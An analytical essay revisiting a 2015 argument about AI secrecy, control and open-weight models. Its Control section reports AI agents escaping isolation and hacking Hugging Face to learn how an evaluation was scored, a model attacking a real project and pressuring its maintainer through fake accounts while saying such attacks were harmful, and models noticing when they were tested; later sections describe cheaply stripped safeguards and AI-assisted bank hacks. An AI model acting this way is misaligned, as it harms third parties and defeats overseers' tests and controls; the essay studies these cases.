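Even so, such a takeoff in 2027 would start from AI that already does advanced mathematics, while the one in Alexander's post started from a toy. Alexander expected little time between the first useful AI and AI that nobody controls. But customers have been paying for GPT-3 and its successors since 2020, so developers and outsiders have had more than six years to study useful systems.

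Hibbard's reply has held up well on computing power, since by 2017 Sutskever was telling Musk that a competitive laboratory needed a much larger cluster. Hibbard was less right about efficiency, where he thought there would be little left to gain. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes says that a very large part of the recent acceleration in research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

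Alexander was only partly right about secrecy. Outsiders can easily spot a giant data centre, but they can't see how good its models are. The public learned of OpenAI's acceleration because OpenAI chose to publish its figures.

### Control

Alexander's remark about rats and humans came in a reply to a reader called Daniel, who thought research could settle whether control would be a problem. Daniel rephrased the control problem as whether bugs get worse as programs approach human intelligence. He argued that if AI was currently as smart as a flatworm, and OpenAI showed that AI as smart as a rat was already full of unexpected bugs, that would be good evidence for regulating the whole field, including private companies. If some designs stayed safe as they got smarter and others did not, OpenAI could publish the difference, so that everyone else could be made to use the safe ones.

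Alexander replied that tests on weak systems might be falsely reassuring. Evolution gave animals a sex drive so that they would reproduce. This worked for flatworms, rats, cows and monkeys, but humans became smart enough to invent contraceptives. In an example he borrowed from Yudkowsky, if you ask a dog to make you happy, it will lick you, and a person will buy you a present, but a superintelligence might open your skull and attach electrodes to your pleasure centre, which you couldn't have predicted from the dog's behaviour.

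Another commenter thought that evolution would catch up in ten or twenty generations, because people who wanted children would have more of them. Someone else answered that this assumes humanity would survive the mistake and be able to correct it. That objection is central, because trial and error works on AI only if people survive the errors.

Daniel recognised the pattern in Alexander's examples. He wrote that programs already exploited loopholes in how people defined a problem, such as one that won a space-fleet game by destroying its own ships. He agreed that a human-level AI would be more dangerous because it could deceive people about what it was doing.

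Two incidents from July 2026 bear on this exchange. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

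In the other incident, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and uninvolved person did not make it attack less often. Asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic noted in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the model's cyber safeguards had been switched off for the test, so ordinary customers were not using it in that state.

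Alexander wrote that a smart AI might understand that its makers did not intend its goals and pursue them anyway. Claude Mythos 5 came uncomfortably close to this when what it did in the attack differed from what it said about it. The OpenAI case looks more like Daniel's space-fleet program, since its agents also pursued a score, but these could also reach a company outside the test. Both incidents support the post's premise that control is hard.

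They support its conclusion less. Both companies take safety seriously and test for it, and neither had released the weights of the model involved, so no one like Dr. Amoral had downloaded them. Keeping a model closed isn't enough to keep it under control, and Alexander's argument relied heavily on giving Dr. Good time to test in private.

Someone who favours secrecy could answer that if careful companies have this much trouble, careless ones would do worse with the same models. A company can also withdraw or retrain a closed model, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. This is a fair reply, and the UK institute found that newer Claude models attacked less. So the incidents are stronger evidence against trusting closed laboratories than for releasing weights.

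This evidence supports Daniel's argument fairly well. Serious failures showed up while people could still stop the systems and study them, and outside investigators published what they found, none of which required releasing a model. But Alexander's worry about reassuring tests still holds, because the newer Claude models also more often produced statements that they were being tested. A model that behaves well when it detects a possible test may not behave well otherwise, and more tests of the same kind won't show whether it does.

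### Good and amoral developers

Hibbard asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good. He pointed to Volkswagen, which could make false claims about what its emissions software did because the code was a trade secret. He did not think humanity should trust its fate to any organisation that built AI in secret.

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran into this problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Alexander wanted Dr. Good to think this way, but the redactions also meant that the public had to take METR's word for much of what was happening inside a leading laboratory.

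Ben Hoffman, another writer in the rationalist community, argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) that if OpenAI's work was relevant to superintelligence, its mere existence made an arms race with DeepMind more likely, even before it published anything. With a comfortable lead, DeepMind could have stopped to check its work. With a close competitor, each side would trust itself more than the other and might skip safety steps to reach superintelligence first. Citing Alexander's post, Hoffman added that publishing results made this worse by helping still more competitors.

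Alexander thought it more likely that OpenAI's work was not relevant to superintelligence. In that case, sharing it was a public good, and the harm was that OpenAI drew money and attention away from groups working on long-term safety. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, had just made its biggest grant ever to get a seat on OpenAI's board. The grant was larger than its recent grants to four AI safety organisations combined.

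The first half of Hoffman's argument now looks stronger than the second, given how far OpenAI's models have come. Nobody can say whether DeepMind would have used a longer lead to be careful, and Google had commercial reasons to hurry anyway. But the pattern Hoffman described has repeated. Dario Amodei, whom he mentioned as an OpenAI researcher and co-author of an AI safety paper, now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

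*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Two months later, METR reported that his own company was speeding up. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one, so this is not necessarily hypocrisy. But Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral are not very useful names for actual developers, because the same company can test its models carefully and still release the next one sooner than it would like.

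Alexander partly anticipated this in 2015, ending the post by saying he had hoped everyone involved would be better at cooperating. Secrecy doesn't obviously help them cooperate. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors where the company stood, but he thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. He hoped the figures would give the industry a scientific basis for agreeing on a pace.

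### Which of the four worlds?

So far the record best fits the combination Alexander left out, slow takeoff and hard control. AI took years to progress from recognising objects to its current abilities, and several companies stayed close to one another throughout. They still don't reliably control what they build. Their failures have been recoverable, but that may owe as much to the models' limits as to the developers' skill.

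The speed of progress is the part most likely to change. If the acceleration of 2026 continues, the world could move into the scenario that worried Alexander most, in which progress is fast and AI is hard to control. The first developers to get there would probably be a few companies with enormous data centres and their own safety teams, and the urgent question would be whether they could agree to slow down.

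## What has happened where powerful models were released openly?

OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their strongest models closed, so evidence of what happens when anyone can download a powerful model has to come from other developers, which have released such models since 2023. Early responses to OpenAI's plan had already suggested that the results would depend on which parts of an AI a developer shared.

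### Which parts to share

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which circulated in 2016 and was published in 2017, Bostrom expected openness to do mostly good in the near term, because more people could use existing methods at little cost. He worried about the end of the race to superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so they finish closer together. Suppose that making an AI safe takes six months of extra work after the AI is ready. A developer with a long lead can do that work, but one with a short lead would be overtaken by someone less careful. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower.

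This is Alexander's race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, but it can happen whenever the lead is shorter than the time safety work takes, even if AI takes longer than a month to go from cow-level intelligence to superintelligence. Bostrom also doubted Altman's idea that many AIs would restrain a bad one. He argued that AIs built from the same published code might all have the same flaw, and that the existence of many competing humans had done little to protect the other hominid species.

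Bostrom judged each kind of openness separately. He thought sharing safety methods was unambiguously good, as long as it didn't give away too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about a project's goals. Openness about capabilities would help the world prepare but might intensify the race. He considered scientific results and source code fairly safe to share while advanced AI was far off, but riskier as it got close. A project could therefore start open and close later, as Sutskever had privately proposed for OpenAI. But Bostrom saw that if a developer can reverse its openness, nobody can treat it as a firm promise to share the benefits.

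In *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) also wanted separate decisions about sharing papers, data and code. She argued that papers and data were less dangerous to share than code, since it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper. She thought releasing all the code for a human-level AI would be extremely unsafe, because anyone with enough computing power could run it and nobody might be able to shut it down. But a developer could publish the code that defines an AI's objective and withhold the code that pursues it, so that outsiders could check the objective. She suggested that the leading companies agree on joint guidelines.

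Ben Goertzel, one of the people behind the open source AI project OpenCog, thought this kind of caution overlooked how openness would change the AI itself. In *Transparent AGI*, a March 2016 post on his blog The Multiverse According to Ben, he granted that any given system might be safer if a well-chosen group controlled it. But he expected open development to produce a sturdier and more beneficial system, because its developers would be more varied and not biased by commercial goals. He also thought companies' secrets would leak anyway as employees changed jobs. He admitted that secrecy would make more sense if human-level AI depended on one simple trick.

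The later debate was mostly about model weights, which neither Bostrom nor Krakovna listed as a separate component. Goertzel's idea has hardly been tested, because companies have usually built their open models in private and then published the finished product. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

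### From Llama to the Chinese models

Meta did the most to continue the openness that OpenAI abandoned. In February 2023 it offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them publicly. Meta made the next version, Llama 2, available for most commercial uses that July. A year later it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), that version was only 71 days behind the best closed models. Meta then became less open too. Epoch AI lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available through an API.

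By then Chinese companies had taken the lead in open weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems before answering. It alarmed American companies, and Altman made his "wrong side of history" remark soon afterwards. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. The paper says that two Chinese models of 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue.

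The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wrote in *Two Loops* (2026) that most Chinese laboratories now publish their code and weights and charge far less than foreign competitors. Wide use helps them improve their models, which attracts more users.

American companies are among those users. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two congressional committees published a report on the trend, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of its figures. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, and estimates that replacing one could take six months. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales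 figures would not capture much of this use.

### How far behind are they?

Raschka counts the days from when a closed model on the market first matched an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

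Other analysts get somewhat different answers. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds a longer lag on the private ones, whose questions developers can't see, so public scores may overstate open models' abilities. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also covers hacking, but uses an index that Epoch AI compiles.

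| Source | Ability measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General | 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months (best Chinese model), 6 months (best American model) |

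These figures compare open models with closed ones that customers can use. Companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the true lag is longer. Even so, secrecy has kept the closed companies only months ahead on every measure.

One reason may be that selling access to a model lets rivals learn from its answers. A report from the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China cites federal investigations which found that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. The chairmen have a political interest in crediting American technology for Chinese progress. But if they are even partly right, Dr. Amoral can learn from Dr. Good's product even when Dr. Good keeps his plans secret.

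### Why a release is permanent

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the control that OpenAI kept by selling access to GPT-3. As AISI points out, people can run copies on private machines that nobody monitors. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection, because users can undo that training. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. People can also adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, so finding every copy would be difficult.

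Some open models have weak safeguards to begin with. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, and found that it would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. In AISI's tests, safeguards were only a slight obstacle.

The best-documented harm so far came in South Korea in the autumn of 2026, when someone used AI agents to break into banks and other financial companies. In *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, Smalley (2026) calls it the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Park (2026) reports in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* that by mid-October the attacks had affected 16 companies and exposed about 100,000 personal records.

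It is harder to say how much open weights contributed. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports the security company CrowdStrike's finding that the attacker combined a Chinese hacking tool with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, and ran them through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. People can use GLM-5.3 without downloading it if they pay a company that hosts it. Regulators also found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial companies they reviewed, so the attacker may not have needed the best AI. The case shows that people use these models for serious crime, but not that the crime depended on anyone publishing the weights.

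### Has Dr. Amoral downloaded the plans?

The most careless person in the world can now download a model only a few months behind the best ones on the market. Alexander's prediction that this person would also be the first to run a dangerous new AI at full power has not come true. Closed companies have reached each new level first, and everyone else has followed months later with abilities that those companies had already tested.

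The cost of computing helps explain this, much as Hibbard expected. Someone who downloads a model can run it, but training a more powerful successor still takes a large cluster. Followers do need less computing than leaders. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is still far out of reach for an individual. Its speculative estimate for GPT-5, which came out five months earlier and scored only slightly higher, is about eleven times as large.

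Computing costs do much less to prevent misuse, because the developer has already paid for the training. In one of AISI's tests, a model attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, so it is easier to attack than a real target. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older, at an estimated $46 per attempt, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5. The record is therefore more reassuring about Dr. Amoral than about Dr. Evil, the deliberate wrongdoer.

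The lag gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before criminals have the same tools, but people dispute whether a few months are enough. An online essay, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"...*, criticises forecasters for hardly discussing open models. Its main target is AI 2027, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in 2025, with Alexander as a co-author. The scenario's characters are terrified of losing control of a model in one year. The critic asks why, if open models are a year behind, nobody in the scenario is afraid the next year, when everyone can download an equally capable model.

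Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, replied that during an explosion of AI progress, a year-old model would be irrelevant because governments would have much stronger AIs that could catch a terrorist group or limit the damage it did. He said he wasn't confident of this. His answer is reasonable if takeoff is fast and the stronger AIs obey their owners. If either assumption fails, the old model is as dangerous as it was a year earlier, and far more people have it.

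A reader of the same exchange also complicated the reassurance about computing, noting that step-by-step reasoning had turned out to be surprisingly cheap to add to an existing model. In one case, about $4,500 of extra training made a small model competitive with the best ones at high school mathematics, though it was hopeless at almost everything else. If the next important advance is as cheap, people could add it to weights they already have, without a large cluster.

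### What open models are good for

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights, and AISI's researchers use open models for it. Companies and hospitals can run an open model on their own machines without sending data to its developer. They also see it as an advantage that a release can't be reversed, because nobody else can change or withdraw the copy they rely on.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open technology, puts the most weight on competition and ownership. In September 2026 it found that the best open model scored three points below the best closed one on a standard index and cost 60 per cent as much. It also describes uses that a large company would have little reason to support. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, and farmers in East Africa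 use phones with no signal to diagnose disease in cassava leaves.

This is roughly what OpenAI's founders said they wanted, and it has made AI harder for one company to control. But open release depends on a few wealthy developers who can stop at any time, as Meta's change of course suggests. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If releases stopped, people could keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would soon be out of date.

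### Concentration of power and Plan A

In 2015 Alexander made light of monopoly: "So Google takes over the world? Fine." He now takes the danger much more seriously. His *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) presents the AI Futures Project's proposal for how the United States should handle advanced AI. The plan is written as a scenario, which Alexander says begins with the world heading for a poorly controlled intelligence explosion, a period of rapid AI self-improvement that "either ends the world or dooms it to permanent techno-oligarchy". About the real world, he says that if AI 2027 is right, such an explosion could come in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and the likely outcome would be "oligarchy or extinction".

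Alexander doesn't say the two outcomes are equally bad. But the worse permanent oligarchy is, the weaker his old argument for secrecy becomes, because it relied on domination by a company being an acceptable tradeoff. He isn't a listed author of Plan A, but he contributed some writing to it, though less than to AI 2027. He calls Plan A "our best hope to do something actually good".

As Alexander describes it, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of AI chips. They would trace an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them into licensed data centres that both countries could inspect. Companies would still train and sell AI, up to a limit that the two governments would raise together, and people everywhere could use it. The models' weights would stay in the data centres, secured so tightly that stealing them over the network would take decades.

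The AI Futures Project also proposes "total research transparency". Nearly all algorithms, code and experiments would be public, and anyone could buy computing time to run experiments on the newest models, but nobody could take a copy of the weights. The project also estimated how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under two stricter regimes.

| Regime | What outsiders would learn | Estimated leak |
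|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all algorithms, code and experiments | about 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Edited reports from auditors, plus whatever researchers remember when they leave the secure site | about 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, because researchers stay on site and can't send information out | about 14% |

The project calls these very rough guesses and says it has no security expertise. If they are roughly right, ordinary secrecy protects less than Alexander assumed in 2015, since almost half of the progress leaks under the middle regime. In return for the extra leakage, the project expects better regulation, because independent scientists could check companies' safety claims. It also expects that training an AI with hidden loyalties to its maker would be harder, and that companies would have less reason to race for a new algorithm if competitors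 would see it at once.

Plan A reverses the position on publishing research in Alexander's 2015 post but keeps his position on weights. In that post, Dr. Good's mistake was to put his results on the internet. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because Dr. Amoral needed both the plans and a supercomputer. Alexander wanted to keep the plans from him, while Plan A would take away the supercomputer. Without that control over chips, publishing everything would lead back to the close race that Bostrom feared.

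Alexander deserves neither credit nor blame for this reversal. His introduction supports mutual inspection and guarded data centres but doesn't mention making algorithms public, and he hasn't become an advocate of open weights. In April 2025 he predicted that AI would frighten people with hacking before bioterrorism, and that governments would then restrict open source AI unless someone could guarantee that people couldn't train the models to hack. The Korean attacks fit the first part of that prediction. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated and rejected a ban on open weights shortly before the attacks came to light.

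A METR researcher, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, supports total research transparency after months of trying to assess AI companies from outside. METR had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could redact their answers. A friend compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. But the researcher expects a more limited system of outside audits, because full transparency would cost the world's most powerful companies extremely valuable secrets and the United States much of its lead over China.
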